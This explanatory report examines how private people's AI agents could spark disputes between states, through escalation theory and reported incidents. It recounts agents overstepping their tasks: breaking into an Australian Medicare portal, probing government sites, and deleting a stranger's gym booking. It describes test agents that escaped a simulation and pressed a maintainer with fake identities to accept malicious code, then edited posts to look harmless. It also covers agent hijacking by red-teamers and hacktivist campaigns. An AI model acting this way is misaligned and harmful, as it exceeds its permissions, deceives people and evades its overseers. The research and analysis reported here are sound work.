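# Private individuals' AI agents and unintended escalation between states

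## How could a private person's AI agent start a dispute between states?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, that pursues a goal over many steps with little or no human direction. Many private individuals now run agents, which can reach computers abroad as easily as nearby ones. When an agent damages a system in another country, the government there has to work out who was responsible. It may mistakenly blame another government and retaliate, and that government may retaliate in turn.

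People feared that a private person could set off such a chain of events long before AI agents existed. In the film *WarGames* (1983), a teenager almost starts a third world war by breaking into a military computer. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, a screening of the film may have led Ronald Reagan to draw up the first presidential order on the security of government computers.

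No publicly known dispute between states has begun with a private person's AI agent. One may have gone unrecognised, since a government that mistook an agent for a rival state's hackers might never learn of its mistake.

### Agents and the people who run them

A language model on its own only produces text. In an agent, a program gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model writes out an action, and the program carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next action. This cycle can repeat many times without the user looking.

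Some people install this surrounding program themselves. A popular choice is OpenClaw, open-source software that the developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It links a model of the user's choice to messaging apps, files, a long-term memory and a scheduler. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) explains that the scheduler, by default, prompts the agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist, which the agent can rewrite. In principle, an agent can therefore keep working for days on a task its user has forgotten. In the paper's trial in early 2026, the scheduler often failed and the agents mostly came back to ask for instructions.

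Nobody has a good count of OpenClaw's users, because they run the software on machines they own or rent. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, put installations in the millions within days of the program suddenly becoming famous in late January 2026, when hobbyists were buying small computers to run their agents around the clock. By mid-February, 196,000 people had starred the project on GitHub, a code-sharing site where a star is roughly a public bookmark (Willison, 2026). Neither number shows how many copies are running today. Version 2.0 has since made the program easier to set up, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026).

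The figures for company-run agents are firmer. Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026 and describes it in *Introducing Muse* (2026) as a personal agent that acts on its own initiative to further its user's goals. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Osmonbekov's *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026) reports that Muse also shops for its users and that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee on the sales.

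Fewer people use Muse regularly than have set it up. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data showing that, a few weeks after the launch, just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week and just over 4 million used it in some way. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in late October that about a quarter of those who had set up Muse used it daily, which would be about 2.5 million people. OpenAI has a rival product, Dots. At least several million private individuals now use an agent in any given week, most of them for errands such as email, calendars and shopping.

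Up to three parties are involved in running an agent. The deployer is the person or body that starts the agent and gives it its goal. The provider is the company that serves the model. The hosting company rents out the machine that runs the program around the model, and may know nothing about the agent beyond a customer's payment details. In the trial by Shapira and colleagues, the researchers were the deployers and Fly.io was the hosting company. Two of the six agents used Claude Opus, a model from Anthropic. The other four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer's servers.

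These roles can merge or disappear. Meta supplies Muse and also runs the virtual machine it works on. TechRadar's *How to self-host your own AI agent* warns that with company-run services like this, the user's files and prompts all pass through somebody else's servers. A person who runs an open-weight model on a home computer has neither a provider nor a hosting company, and the only record of what the agent was told may be on that computer. Company-run agents may also leave less evidence in future. Сизов reports that Meta is planning a version of Muse whose contents even Meta could not view.

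### A port in state D

Suppose an importer in state A has a container waiting at a port in state D. She rents a server from a hosting company in state B, installs an agent on it, and connects the agent to a model from a company in state C. A and D are in a crisis over a disputed strait. One night the port authority's booking system fails. Lorries queue for miles and ships wait offshore. The port authority uses its records to trace the trouble to a server in B.

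This could have happened in three ways. In the first, the importer was angry with D and deliberately told her agent to shut down the port. Private people have attacked foreign computers out of patriotism for decades, and an agent makes someone with little skill a more capable attacker. Michael Dalton, a researcher at OpenAI, expects attackers to deploy groups of agents on purpose, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*.

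In the second, she asked only for the earliest possible collection slot. The agent found that the booking system let any customer cancel any other customer's slot, and it cancelled several hundred. Something similar has happened on a smaller scale. Axios reports that an Australian man asked his agent to move him up the waiting list for a gym class, and it removed a stranger's booking. Shapira and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They place their agents at level two on a scale of autonomy from zero to five. Agents at that level can carry out well-defined tasks alone but cannot reliably recognise when a task is beyond their abilities and a human should take over.

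In the third case, someone other than the agent's deployer was giving the orders. An agent that reads email and chat receives text from strangers and from its deployer through the same channels, and it can confuse the two. Shapira and colleagues had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to break their agents. Some agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, some were vulnerable to people posing as their owners, and in some cases the researchers partly took over the system. Other attempts failed. The agents recognised one set of malicious instructions sent to all of them, and they refused to help forge an email. The trial shows that such takeovers are possible, but it can't measure how common they are among millions of ordinary users, because it covered only a handful of agents and the researchers were invited to attack them.

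All three versions could look much the same from D, where the port receives harmful requests from a server in B. Distinguishing an attack from a blunder or a hijacking requires records of what the importer typed and what the agent read, and those records are in A, B or C.

### From the port to a quarrel between governments

Six steps separate the agent's first request from an exchange between states, and at each step something has to go wrong, or at least happen in a particular way.

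1. The agent acts on a foreign system and does harm. The model has to go along with the action, any monitoring by the provider has to miss it or catch it too late, and the port's own software has to let it through.
2. The port notices, and takes what it sees for a hostile act. Many incidents end here, because the victim puts the trouble down to a fault or to ordinary crime. Lin (2012), in an article on escalation in cyberspace, stresses how much background noise there is: criminals and bored teenagers attack government networks constantly, and hardly any of it has strategic meaning.
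3. Investigators name a source. They can stop too soon, at the server in B, and draw in a state that has no part in the quarrel. Or they can trace the rental payment to A and fail to find out whether the customer works for A's government.
4. D's government decides whom to blame. Here the error is to treat a private person as an arm of the state. Lin expects this of patriotic hackers, whose attacks an adversary may read as ordered, blessed or at least tolerated by their government, and in the worst case as an officially approved first strike.
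5. D responds, and does so against A as a state. It might expel diplomats, impose sanctions or break into A's networks. At the far end are missiles. A request for help from A's police would be a response too, but a harmless one.
6. A responds in turn. A's government knows that it ordered nothing, so D's move looks to it like aggression without a cause.

A chain this long usually breaks. If each of the five links after the agent's act had a one in ten chance of leading to the next, and the links were independent, one harmful act in 100,000 would end in an exchange between states. If each chance were one in two, one act in 32 would. These numbers are invented, but they show why the timing of the incident matters so much, because a crisis between A and D would raise the chances at several links at once.

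Lin gives several reasons to expect this. Leaders who already distrust each other are less careful about checking who attacked them. They feel pressure to act at once, while the extent of the damage is still unclear, and may assume the worst. A's denials will not help much, and even a real effort by A to stop its own hackers may look insincere. The crisis can also mislead investigators. Lin notes that an attacker is harder to identify in quiet times, when the political situation suggests no obvious culprit. In the port case it suggests A, so D's investigators may quickly blame A and be wrong.

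### Kinds of escalation

Strategists classify escalation by the intent of those responsible. In deliberate escalation, the simplest kind, a government intensifies a conflict on purpose, for example to gain an advantage or to punish an opponent.

Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as escalatory. The idea owes much to the political scientist Barry Posen. In a war in Europe, for example, a NATO navy hunting Soviet submarines might have sunk some that carried nuclear missiles, and Moscow might have taken this for the start of a nuclear attack. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, Posen (1982) urged leaders on both sides to recognise such escalatory pressures in advance. His book *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992) argued that nuclear escalation could grow out of ordinary conventional fighting, without an accident and without anyone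 wanting it.

Accidental escalation follows from an act that nobody in authority intended, such as when a bomb hits the wrong target or a unit acts without orders. In August 1940 German bombers struck London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, and Germany began its bombing campaign against British cities soon after.

The failure at the port fits loosely under accidental escalation. Lin defines that kind by effects that were unintended "by those who ordered them", and no official ordered anything at the port. All three versions qualify under the broader definition, an act that nobody in authority intended. The angry importer meant to attack, but A's government did not intend her to. D's reply is then deliberate escalation, and it is also inadvertent if D considers it measured while A sees an unprovoked attack, so a single incident can involve all three kinds.

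The labels matter because the remedies differ. A threat can deter a government from escalating on purpose but not from an act it never chose, though it might push A's government to watch its own residents more closely. To guard against a misreading, D needs better information before it replies.

A fourth idea is catalytic war, in which a third party sets two states against each other. Lin describes how one party can attack a second and make the attack seem to come from a third, so that the victim strikes back at the wrong target. A bolder instigator might attack both states so that each blames the other, which would work best when they were already at odds. The term comes from a Cold War fear that never came true. As Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* explains, the fear was that a small or new nuclear power would provoke a war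 between the United States and the Soviet Union and come through it unharmed, like a catalyst in a chemical reaction.

Many strategists thought the idea unworkable. Johnson (2021), in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that digital technology is making it more plausible, including for non-state groups. The support for this is mostly hypothetical scenarios, but according to the Modern War Institute, something close happened in 2016. A website published a false report that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons, and Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan had them too. A private publisher had brought two nuclear powers to step five, though only in words, and a prompt denial from Israel's defence ministry was enough to stop the escalation there.

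Only some of the routes to the port are catalytic in this sense. An importer who wants her container is not trying to set A against D, but a stranger who takes over her agent might be. The stranger would not need to fabricate a false trail, because the agent's actions would already lead back to a real person in A.

*Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have broken out without policymakers authorising them. An agent cannot authorise a war. However it came to disrupt the port, people in D's government would still have to decide to blame A and to act on it, and they could wait. But governments expel diplomats, impose sanctions or break into each other's networks over much less than it takes to start a war.

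## What can one person's agents do, on purpose or by accident?

The port in state D is invented, but AI agents have already broken into real systems, including some in other countries. In some cases nobody had asked for an attack, and in others a person wanted one and the agent did much of the work. There is no public sign that any government blamed another for any of these break-ins.

### A place in the queue

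The clearest accident involving a private person is the gym booking mentioned earlier. The man, called Andrew in press reports from August 2026, was using OpenClaw to book his morning workouts. According to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, the agent found a way around the gym's booking limits and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could also move him up a waiting list. The agent tried removing the customer at the head of the list, and the removal went through, moving Andrew from fourth place to third. When he asked the agent to put the customer back, it replied that it couldn't.

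The only known harm was that a stranger lost a place in the queue for an exercise class. Andrew deployed the agent, and no evidence suggests that it acted across a border or that any government took an interest.

The story may be unreliable because it rests mainly on what Andrew told ABC News. Many readers doubted him, since he works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses. He was reportedly using one of Anthropic's Claude models, but nobody has said which. Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, told Information Age that any program of this kind could have done the same, and that the latest models from the leading companies usually refuse.

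### The Medicare portal

A more serious accident, caused by a company's agent, did cross a border. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing a model for internal use only. An agent running on the model was assigned to research medical spending, and it broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that OpenAI explained the model lacked the safeguards on its public products.

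Australia's government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the affair in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct what happened. In Australian time, the main events were these:

- 19 June: Between about four and five in the morning, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare portal, got in, and retrieved both public and non-public data.
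- 12 August: By this date OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally, after a review of past training and test runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. It used an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody noticed the message that day.
- 11 September: Staff found the email during a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
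- 15 September: The agency's security team confirmed that the portal had a flaw.
- 24 September: The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public. His own office had learned of the breach only nine days after OpenAI's email.

Australians therefore heard of the break-in 97 days after it happened, and OpenAI had known for at least six weeks of that time.

The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of some internal files and written a small test file, and that there was no evidence that it had reached patient records or deleted anything. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Albanese gave a similar account, saying that an agent had "infiltrated an Australian Government website" and that the portal held non-sensitive statistics. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and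 cyber defence agency, was helping to find out whether the agent had affected other government systems.

Albanese's complaint was with a company. He called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Queenslander's *‘Only do it together’* (2026) notes that he addressed the General Assembly a day after the disclosure. Global Issues' *Australia urges global cooperation on climate, AI checks and international law* (2026) reports that he used the speech to ask countries to work together on AI, the climate and the breakdown of international rules.

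OpenAI apologised within the week. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it admitted that its models had entered Australian government websites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better. Albanese then called the company constructive and open. On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that the company said there that it had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat. The breach led to a government taskforce and strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

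An American company's agent broke into the Australian government's computers, and the result was an apology and a hearing. It did not become a quarrel between states because the two governments are allies, there was no crisis between them, and the data was uninteresting. Most importantly, nobody in Canberra had to guess who was responsible. Services Australia seems to have missed the intrusion entirely until OpenAI reported it by email and identified who was responsible.

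If a private person's agent caused a breach abroad, that person would probably not report it. OpenAI found the breach because it had kept records of its agents' work and eventually reviewed them. Few private users would do that, and many of those who did would hesitate to tell a foreign government what they had found.

### Agents in search of statistics

The Medicare agent was one of many that went too far while looking for ordinary information. On the day of Albanese's announcement, the research organisation Transluce published the first of two reports on such agents. That report, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), describes three failed hacking attempts in May and June. The targets were a university library in New Mexico, the public statistics site Data USA, and the same Australian health institute that the Medicare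 agent had tried first.

These tasks were unrelated to hacking. The agents were trying to retrieve data and turned to attacks when normal methods failed. The researchers tied two of the three attempts to OpenAI's agents because the targets, tactics and timing matched activity OpenAI had already admitted was its own. The researchers' records also overlap with a better-known incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

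A week later, the same group reported in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) that on 17 June agents had sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, including one crude hacking attempt. The agents appeared to be working on a question from a public benchmark (a standard set of problems for testing models): which of four southern states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of pupils reported as victims of race-related bullying? More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". The department said it had seen no effect on its services.

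The Canadian target was Library and Archives Canada, a federal agency. On 28 May and 9 June it received 899 requests related to divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and 13 of these contained attacks. The attacks all seem to have failed, and the Canadian government found no indication that anyone had compromised its systems, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026).

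The behaviour in this case resembled that of OpenAI's agents, but Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute it to them. Four months after the first attempt, nobody could say publicly whose agents had tried to break into a Canadian government agency. This uncertainty mattered little because the attempt was feeble and the target was a list of Edwardian divorces.

The researchers found the requests to both agencies in the records of a Portuguese web archive, which had passed them on. If the agents behind the Education Department requests belonged to OpenAI, an American company's software sent requests to an American government website through Portugal. An investigator who traced those requests only as far as the archive would have attributed them to the wrong country.

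Agents also probed many other American sites, including those of the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, and agencies in five states. This probing fell short of hacking but sometimes broke the sites' rules. Cable and colleagues found no case in this data where an agent reached anything that was not already public. But a burst of odd requests to the Department of War can look like scouting before an attack, and the department would have had no easy way to tell that the sender was looking for statistics.

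Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reported earlier in September that agents apparently built by OpenAI had accessed sites without permission and posted messages on them to communicate with each other. The security firm Asymmetric Security then spent 48 hours going through public records. Its report, *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), found that agents had got into staging environments, the private test versions of websites, and had probed the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic. Some records were missing or out of reach, so the team could not rule out that agents had seen sensitive data.

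### A government test that reached real people

In a case that July, the deployer was the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests what new models can do before their public release. AISI built simulated computer networks and told agents to break into them, running the exercise 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) reports that in 10 of those runs, agents went outside the simulation and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

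Anthropic's Mythos 5 took seventeen of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. The Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs in which AISI used it, or about one in five.

In the worst sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project, software that anyone can read and propose changes to. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone objected in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also tried to get real people to run files it sent them. Another agent left public notes offering to cooperate with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used its instructions.

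The maintainer refused the code. A wary member of the public ran it, but in an isolated environment made for that purpose. AISI found no resulting harm. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut everything down within about an hour.

The agents acted through GitHub, an American company, so the activity very probably crossed a border, although AISI does not say where the people involved live. No state complained. If the attack had worked, other governments could have asked whether Britain was legally responsible, since AISI is part of the British state.

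AISI made the test unusually permissive. It gave the agents open access to the internet and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. It did not tell the agents to leave real people alone, because it did not think this was necessary. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it had to exceed its limits to finish the task. That explains only part of the behaviour, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. AISI is also unsure when the agents understood that the people were real.

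At around the same time, Meta and Anthropic reported incidents during their own testing. One of Meta's models hacked another company after a configuration error gave it internet access.

### People who meant to attack

In spring 2026 one French speaker used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, along with companies that supply their software. Anthropic describes the case in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on the worst abuse it found between December 2025 and August 2026. The company calls this person a hacktivist, meaning someone who attacks computer systems for a political cause without working for a state.

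Working alone, the hacktivist targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. The stolen data included details of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student application records, some of them from minors. One campaign platform yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The hacktivist combined this with data from older leaks and built a dark web search engine that let anyone look up people connected with the targeted political movement.

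Sub-agents did much of the scouting and checked each other's findings. For comparison, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage in the same report targeted a little over 20 organisations. That group's targets were harder, so the hacktivist was not necessarily as capable. But Anthropic argues that skill no longer distinguishes state hackers from private ones, which makes investigations harder.

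Anthropic does not say where the hacktivist lived, and it names no government sponsor. The attacks probably crossed borders, given the range of targets. The campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a paid service, so the hacktivist's traffic mixed with that of the keys' rightful owners. An investigator who traced the attacks only as far as a customer's account would have identified a victim of the theft.

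The second case is harder to classify. Anthropic traced an espionage operation to a group of Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. It identified two of them as undergraduates on a computing course, but the group had other members too. One of the students had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive hacking.

The group's agents worked around the clock, often while their owners were away. One set hunted for zero-days, flaws that a product's maker does not yet know about, and found more than a dozen possible ones in network equipment in one month. Another 13 agents ran on a schedule and collected public documents, including material from US military websites. Altogether the group targeted about 50 organisations. It took student data from an education company and citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses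 from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

The operators broke into networks themselves only inside China and left intrusions abroad to automated systems. They might have been ambitious students building a portfolio, contractors, or something closer to spies. Anthropic notes that what they collected matched the interests of a state intelligence service, but it does not say that the Chinese government directed or paid them. The Southeast Asian government would have less evidence than Anthropic about who the operators were and whether a state was behind them, because it could not see their conversations with Claude.

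Private criminals have operated on an even larger scale. Anthropic describes suspected members of ShinyHunters, a loose group known for stealing data and demanding money for it. One of them broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another step of that attack, agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. At an energy company, the attackers claimed they could control the electric-car chargers in customers' homes, which, if true, means private individuals came close to doing physical damage.

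Anthropic says these are the most notable cases it found and are not typical. People still chose the targets and decided what to do with the results, and in several of the most serious break-ins a human directed every step. But the attackers did not need Anthropic's most powerful classes of model, which were involved in only one case of abuse in the report, of a different kind.

### What ordinary attackers ask for

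*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader sample and gives a less dramatic picture. It examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of the account holders wanted help with preparation, and about two thirds had Claude write or refine malware. Only 54 (6.5 per cent) used it to move between machines inside a network they had already entered, the part of an attack that used to demand the most from a human.

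Anthropic gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100, and the share with at least a medium score rose from 33 per cent in the first six months of the year to 56 per cent in the second. More people with little or moderate skill were using Claude in live attacks. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28).

The score behind these figures adds up how threatening the person seems, how much the model contributed, and how much damage was done or possible. Because the parts are added rather than multiplied, an account can score highly without a known victim, so the figures are not a count of successful attacks. Guru and colleagues also chose accounts for which they had plenty of detail, and they accept that better detection may explain some of the rise. The study does not cover rival models or attackers who escaped notice, and the researchers do not report how many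 of the accounts belonged to private individuals.

Deliberate misuse is better documented than accidents. Several private individuals have used agents running on commercially available models to break into many organisations at once. Most of the evidence on accidents with private users' agents comes from a single case involving a man and his gym.

### Would private users' agents do the same?

Companies and a government institute produced almost all the accidents, under conditions that few private users share. OpenAI's agent ran on an internal model without the usual safeguards, and AISI had removed the filters on purpose. AISI warns that it cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, and it reports seeing no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

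The tasks were also different. OpenAI's agents were looking for obscure figures that were hard to get, and AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more extreme methods. An agent asked to answer an email has little reason to attack anything. But private users also set frustrating tasks, such as getting tickets to a sold-out concert or a place from a long waiting list. Andrew's agent began to misbehave when the honest way to get what he wanted was to wait.

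The number of tasks people give their agents also matters. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Suppose, very roughly, that one run in a billion ends with a break-in at a government agency. If each of Muse's roughly 2.5 million daily users gave it one task a day, there would be about 900 million tasks and about one break-in a year.

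The true figure could be much higher or lower. Public agents have safeguards that OpenAI's internal model lacked, and most errands are easy, both of which would lower it. But many of OpenAI's runs may never have used the open internet, so the rate among those that did could be much higher, and the review may have missed some cases. The calculation still shows that behaviour too rare for any single user to worry about could occur regularly across a population of users.

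Private users usually have less monitoring than organizations like AISI and OpenAI. AISI had a security team watching its network, and it caught the problem in three days. OpenAI also had a security team, but took up to eight weeks to find the Medicare breach. A person whose agent runs overnight on a rented server usually has nobody watching it. If a company provides the model, its monitoring may catch the agent, but no provider monitors an open-weight model on a home computer. The owner can also run that model without the filters that AISI needed special permission to switch off.

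### Is ordinary security enough?

Many people in the security business are unimpressed by these stories. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that AISI's agents attacked real targets, given that AISI had connected them to the internet and turned off the filters. Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful new products. Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio told Information Age that the disclosures were responsible but had also worked as marketing.

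The more substantial objection is that agents succeed only where security is already weak. The gym's system reportedly never checked whether a customer had the right to cancel another person's booking. The computer scientist Niusha Shafiabady told Information Age that the AI did not create that weakness but only found it faster than a human would. Anthropic says much the same about deliberate attacks, none of which relied on a wholly new technique. On this view the remedy is already familiar, and organisations should fix known flaws, check who is allowed to do what, and be wary of code from strangers.

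There is good evidence for this. The attempts on the Education Department and the Canadian archive failed, and a careful maintainer defeated the worst of AISI's agents. AISI recommends standard security practice as the most effective response, and the Australian government largely does too. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* reports that after the Medicare breach, the Australian Signals Directorate referred organisations to its guidance on AI-enabled attacks, while the Department of Home Affairs issued a binding order to government bodies.

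Many organisations' systems are easy to get into. Services Australia has a security centre that operates day and night, yet an agent looking for spending figures still got into one of its websites. The hacktivist got into a third of the organisations on the list. AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on an alert human, which may not be enough against a more capable agent. Better security would reduce the number of break-ins, but a port authority or a small software company may take years to achieve it, and agents are spreading much faster.

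Security controls also prevent damage better than they prevent suspicion. A ministry that blocks an agent still has a record of someone abroad trying to get in, and during a crisis its officials may want to know who it was.

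## What happened when volunteer hackers joined conflicts between states?

Volunteer hackers are the closest precedent for a private person's agent that causes trouble abroad. They have joined several conflicts between states since 2007, sometimes in their thousands, and some left programs running at home that attacked foreign websites while they slept. No government is publicly known to have started or widened a war because of them. But according to the United States, the Russian state was behind two of the best-known groups, which makes it harder to believe genuine volunteers who say they acted independently.

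### Estonia in 2007

In spring 2007 Estonia's government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn, and Russian nationalists retaliated by organising DDoS (distributed denial of service) attacks, in which many machines flood a website with so much traffic that real visitors can't get through. The speaker of Estonia's parliament compared the campaign to a nuclear explosion. It lasted 22 days, according to *The IT Army of Ukraine* (Soesanto, 2022), a study from ETH Zurich.

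Many people suspected Moscow, but no clear evidence of its involvement has emerged, and no government has officially attributed the campaign to it. Estonian and Western critics shifted to accusing Russia of shielding the attackers, because it had done nothing useful to stop the attacks and would not help Estonia investigate. The dispute went little further than blame. NATO opened a cyber defence centre in Tallinn the following year.

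### The IT Army of Ukraine

On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that the country was creating an "IT army". He asked for developers, designers, copywriters and marketers, and said there would be tasks for everyone, posted on the messaging service Telegram. The first task was to use any kind of cyberattack on 31 websites belonging to Russian banks, businesses and government bodies.

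Soesanto describes Ukraine's IT Army as having two parts. Anyone in the world could join the public part and help carry out DDoS attacks. The other part was an in-house team, probably made up of Ukrainian defence and intelligence staff, which moved on to espionage and, in May 2022, to a destructive attack on a civilian video platform. The think tank CEPA thinks the IT Army's independence from the government creates a legal grey area, while Soesanto thinks the government clearly directed the DDoS campaign.

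The target lists spread quickly. On 18 March the main channel posted the internet address of a Chechen government newspaper, and six other channels and chats repeated it within just over four hours. Volunteers also added to the lists. After the channel named an online pharmacy, a student group found two more of the pharmacy's addresses and passed them on.

Sometimes a volunteer chose the target. In early April one member of the IT Army's chat repeatedly proposed attacking the state system that certifies and taxes every bottle of alcohol in Russia. On 2 May the group took up the idea and credited it to a subscriber. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti then reported that producers and distributors could not ship alcohol for the May holidays because of a large-scale failure in the system.

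Volunteers could let software follow the target lists for them. *Getting Bored of Cyberwar* (2022), by Vu, Thomas and colleagues, describes one tool that fetched each day's targets and another that let people lend their cloud computing accounts for later attacks. *The IT Army of Ukraine*, from the Australian Army Research Centre, describes the result as a botnet, a network of machines that attack together, which in this case people joined willingly. A volunteer could leave the program running all day and attack a Russian shop without knowing its name. An AI agent can also decide for itself what to attack and how.

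Nobody knows how many people took part. Press reports of 300,000 members came from the Telegram channel's subscriber count, which peaked at 307,165 on 26 March 2022. Subscribing took one click and didn't oblige anyone to join the attacks. Soesanto read hundreds of such channels for his research without attacking anyone. The official chat, where people discussed the work, had about 3,200 members. By 10 June the channel had lost almost 48,000 subscribers. Soesanto suspects people left because the novelty had worn off, the tasks were repetitive, and they could see that the attacks made little difference to the war.

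In The Record's *How Ukraine’s volunteer hackers have created a ‘coordinated machine’ around low-level attacks*, Ted, a spokesman for the group, accepts that DDoS attacks won't win the war, but hopes that they wear people down, disrupt business and force companies to spend money on defence. The attacks rarely caused lasting disruption. Exceptions include one that, according to CEPA, drove the largest telecoms operators in Russian-occupied Ukraine offline. CSIS's *The IT Army of Ukraine* finds fewer documented attacks by the group after 2022, partly because other Ukrainian groups had formed. The group was still recruiting in the diaspora in 2025, according to Vilni Media's *Ukraine’s cyber army issues a digital call to arms for the diaspora*.

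Russia knew that many of the volunteers lived outside Ukraine. Its foreign ministry said that by May 2022 more than 65,000 "sofa hackers" from the United States, Turkey, Georgia and the European Union had regularly joined the attacks. Vu and colleagues mention a Czech university where hundreds of users attacked Russian targets for a week after the invasion. Russia could have called this a Czech or NATO attack if it wanted a pretext to retaliate. There is no public sign that it retaliated against any of these countries over their volunteers.

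That is somewhat reassuring, but we may not learn much from it about the port in state D. Russia already had far bigger grievances against these countries, which were arming Ukraine or imposing sanctions, and it had strong reasons to avoid a war with NATO. A few hundred people on a Czech campus were unlikely to change either.

The IT Army had a clearer effect on what Western institutions would tolerate. In May 2022 a European cybersecurity conference in Poland gave awards to the group and to Fedorov. Soesanto accepts that wartime attacks differ from peacetime ones, but he complains that the West was abandoning the standards it had defended since the cyberattacks on Estonia. If a Western government now protests about another country's patriotic hackers or their AI agents, that country will probably cite the awards.

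### How long the enthusiasm lasted

Vu and colleagues, mostly at Cambridge, tried to measure what the volunteers did. They covered the first six months of 2022, from about two months before the invasion to four months after it, with three sets of data:

- about 358,000 reports of defacements, in which an attacker replaces a web page with a message, from five archives where attackers show off their work
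- 1.7 million DDoS attacks recorded by decoy servers around the world
- 441 announcements and about 58,000 replies from the IT Army's Telegram channel.

They also interviewed two defacers, one from a team that had attacked Russian sites and one from a team that had attacked Ukrainian ones.

The invasion caused an immediate jump in defacements of Russian sites, from 0.6 per cent of the world's recorded total on 23 February to 14.5 per cent the next day. That was still only 209 defacements, 178 of them by one person. The surge was over in about two weeks. DDoS attacks on Russia started to climb on 2 March, peaked four days later with 1,137 victims, and fell back after about a month. Ukraine's peaks came later and were also brief. Over the six months, sites in the two countries accounted for about 2 per cent of defacements worldwide.

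Most of these attackers were not campaigning for anything. Almost half of the 5,899 defacements of Russian and Ukrainian sites were done for fun or reputation. Fewer than 5 per cent carried a message supporting Ukraine, and fewer than 2 per cent supported Russia. One defacer left a note on a Russian site saying he had secured it and loved Russia. Judging by the interviews, defacers had run out of targets and lost interest.

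This is strong evidence about defacers and weaker evidence about the IT Army. The decoy servers record only reflected attacks, in which the attacker bounces traffic off other people's machines. They would not record a volunteer's computer sending page requests straight to a Russian bank, and some of the commands that Soesanto saw volunteers sharing sent requests directly in this way. The evidence that the IT Army's volunteers got bored comes mainly from its Telegram channel, where announcements fell from 40 on 27 February to fewer than ten a day after two weeks, although the number of targets per announcement grew. The study also leaves out state operations and stolen data. It shows that a crowd of casual attackers lost interest quickly, but a small, committed group could have continued without appearing in the data.

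### Two Russian groups and their sponsors

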